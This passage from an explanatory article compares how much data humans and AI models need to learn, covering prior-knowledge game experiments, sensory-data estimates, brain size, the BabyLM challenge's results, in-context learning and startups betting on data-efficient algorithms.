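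A reinforcement learning program played a smaller version of the game. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces its character could stand on made no significant difference, because the program had never had this knowledge. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network's built-in bias toward visual similarity.

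The experiment supports the explanation that people learn new tasks quickly because of what they already know, but this knowledge may not account for the whole gap. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the familiar pictures and 6,500 without them, while the program needed about four million either way. Hiding the pictures only reduced the gap from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

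The players could still use other knowledge, such as how things fall and what the arrow keys do. The researchers made another version in which this knowledge didn't help either. They found it extremely hard to finish themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

The experiment doesn't show whether people inherit this knowledge or learn it. Infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they recognize individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The cues that mattered most in the game were the ones that infants start to use earliest. Some of these may be inborn, but people have to learn that keys open doors, and they learn it from the same limited experience as everything else. Prior knowledge therefore better explains why people pick up a game quickly than how they learned so much from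 so few words.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. When the researchers put a princess in plain sight and hid rewards elsewhere, people went straight to the princess. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Counting what people see and hear

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that with all the senses included, a person receives tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. This would shrink the gap to roughly a thousandfold.

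The LessWrong essay counts bits instead, and by this measure a child has received 15 times as much data by age 12 as the model. Each eye sends signals along about a million nerve fibres, at about ten bits a second per fibre. The essay counts the two eyes as 1.2 because they see nearly the same scene. Over the 200 million seconds a child is awake before age 12, this comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at four bits each, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

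Much of that data is repetitive, since a child staring at a wall still receives millions of bits a second. Blind and deaf people are a better test of whether the data matters because, as Patel points out, they have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes makes a similar argument about people born blind and people who are both blind and deaf. He thinks vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data, though he says he hasn't double-checked the figure. If people can go without almost all the data with so little effect on their intelligence, its quantity can't be what makes them intelligent.

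A smaller amount of the right kind of experience could still be important. A blind child handles objects, moves around and hears people talk about what is happening nearby. Even 1% of the essay's total for vision would equal about 15% of the bits in the text corpus.

Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. He gives no measurement, and a deaf child whose family signs fluently may see as much language as a hearing child hears.

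### The size of the brain

Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain may be larger than any of them. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and compares that with about five trillion parameters for a frontier model. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times as large. Under the Chinchilla law, that would cut the data needed to about a quarter, and even unlimited size couldn't close a 50,000-fold gap in data. But the brain might follow a different law.

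One synapse may also be equivalent to more than one parameter. The LessWrong essay cites a study in which it took an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a single brain cell accurately. Byrnes accepts that the idea of the brain as an enormous language model is coherent, but he doesn't believe it. He notes, for example, that the brain learns continually and that its circuits look nothing like the layers of a language model.

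Network size may matter more in self-driving cars. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has thousands of times as many synapses. The essay argues that such a small network needs much more data than a person does to make up for its size.

Byrnes thinks machines lack the right algorithm. He says no existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. If one could, he argues, someone would already have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do. In reply, the essay's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is still far more practice than a teenager gets.

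### Rehearsal and choosing what to learn

People replay memories and imagine what might happen next, so they may learn more than once from each experience. EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 gained a lot from practice inside a learned simulator. A commenter on the essay asked Byrnes whether people might run such simulations unconsciously and orders of magnitude faster than real life. Byrnes doesn't find this plausible.

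Rehearsal would have to be extremely fast to close the gap. At normal speed, eight hours of replay a night would add only half as much experience as 16 waking hours provide. To provide 50,000 times as much practice as those waking hours, the replay would have to run 100,000 times faster than the original experience. Each repetition would also have to teach as much as a new experience, but repeated text loses most of its value after enough passes.

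Another commenter suggests that people learn efficiently because they can seek information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes. A model has no influence over what it reads next in pretraining. Choosing what to observe can save a great deal of data in principle, as in the melting point example, but most of what a child hears is less well targeted.

### A child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge compares models and children on roughly equal amounts of language. Since 2023, researchers have competed to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The standard training collection contains speech to children, other conversations, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026), one of the challenge's scientific aims is to find out which parts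 of human learning are critical to its efficiency.

The BabyLM rules don't limit computation, but since 2025 they have limited models to about ten passes over the training text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons: repeating everything a child hears hundreds of times would be unrealistic, and groups with more computing power had an advantage in the 2024 round.

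GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024, learns both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. The organizers retrained it under the new limit as a 2025 baseline, alongside an ordinary GPT-2. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores for language tasks and for human-likeness, which includes whether the same words are difficult for a model and for human readers.

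| Word limit | What the score measures | 2025 winner | Winner's score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Language tasks | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 100 million | Human-likeness | CLASS-IT | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| 10 million | Language tasks | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| 10 million | Human-likeness | MoEP | 31.5 | 19.8 |

With 100 million words, neither winner matched the best baseline. On language tasks, both winners, Simple Diffusion and AMLM-Hard-Decay, learned by filling in blanks. AMLM-Hard-Decay mostly hides the tokens it predicts worst. Xu and colleagues found that random blanks protect a model from overfitting, so these methods may work for reasons unrelated to how children learn. Curriculum learning, which usually means starting with easier text, was the most popular approach but not among the most effective.

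Pictures and feedback haven't helped models much so far. Choshen and colleagues report that no competition entry trained with images beat the baselines, and none trained with feedback from a larger model beat the entries trained on text alone. These results are weak evidence about how children learn, partly because the organizers supplied the images in a processed form that may have limited the models.

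BabyLM models learn a good deal of grammar. Some distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) find in *BabyLM's First Constructions* that models trained on about as many words as a child encounters learn a wide range of grammatical constructions, including difficult ones.

But their grammar is incomplete. In "What did Anna say that Ben ate?", "what" is the object of "ate", which comes much later. English allows this kind of link in some sentences and forbids it in others, such as "What did Anna meet the man who ate?" *Mind the Gap* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds that BabyLM-scale models learn such links only partly, and often fail to extend them to new constructions or to follow the limits on them.

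The models do worse on meaning and on how language is used. Charpentier and colleagues report that the models score below people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. On a test of basic world knowledge, the models score only slightly above the 50% that guessing would give. They are also much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer.

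The challenge's 2026 round adds a track in which models learn from a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the round's official tests include one that compares the order in which models and children learn words.

### Learning within a prompt

BabyLM models also can't reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt, while large language models can. According to the LessWrong essay, large models often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use new software correctly after reading its documentation once. Their parameters don't change when they do this. Claude Opus 5 solves nearly all ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from a few examples each.

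An adult facing a new task is more like a trained model given a prompt than like a model with random parameters. When a few pages of text can explain the task, the adult and the trained model may both need only a few examples. The 50,000-fold gap is in how much data each needed beforehand. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the internal mechanism for learning from a prompt developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, more than a BabyLM model processes in ten passes over 100 million words.

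But prompts don't replace training for every skill. Patel observes that an educated person can learn a new programming language without the hundreds of experts it takes to teach a pretrained model one skill. A student may practise a textbook problem only once or twice, far less often than a model does in GRPO. People can also retain what they learn and keep improving for years, while a model loses what it learns within a prompt when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it or trains on it.

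### A better algorithm or more computation?

Albert Gu argues in *More learning, less data* that human learning proves a more efficient algorithm, loss function or architecture exists. Patel similarly concludes that people follow a different scaling curve from today's models. Byrnes expects that a single consumer graphics card could train a system with human-level intelligence from scratch, though he bases this mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the EA Forum, also thinks something fundamental is missing, but concludes that such systems are far off because nobody knows how to find it.

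The LessWrong essay argues that most of the gap comes from unequal comparisons, such as comparing an experienced person with an untrained network. It predicts that familiar methods, including learned simulators, replay and synthetic data, will close most of the rest but require more computation. It estimates that training a human-level system would take at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer graphics card.

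Gu's inference is sound, but it doesn't establish how much computation the better method needs. Choshen and colleagues think BabyLM models are unlikely to use more computation than a child's brain, so a child may also use a lot of computation on each word. The reductions in data so far fit the essay's view, since Kim and colleagues needed thousands of times the usual computation to manage with about a fifth of the usual data.

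Other results suggest that computation won't be enough with current methods. In the Slowrun, the last several hundred passes barely lowered the loss. Both views could be right, because the missing algorithm might need more computation than today's methods do.

### Laboratories betting on data efficiency

Investors have put large sums into the search for a better algorithm. Aidan Smith, Ben Spector and Asher Spector founded Flapping Airplanes in 2025. Sequoia, one of its investors, says the company is devoted to solving the data efficiency problem. It raised $180 million in January 2026. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised another $1 billion in October, at four times its January valuation.

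According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models. The company plans to develop new loss functions and may replace gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters. NeuronFeed's startup directory entry, *Flapping Airplanes*, describes the company as keeping its specific research directions secret, so its valuation is better evidence of investors' hopes than of progress. Q Labs has published its methods and the gains it measured in the Slowrun, but only for 100 million tokens of text.

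Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, founded Core Automation to build models that learn continuously and need 100 times less data. The Decoder reports that he was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. If he succeeds, a model that now needs ten trillion tokens would need 100 billion, still 500 times Patel's estimate for a person.
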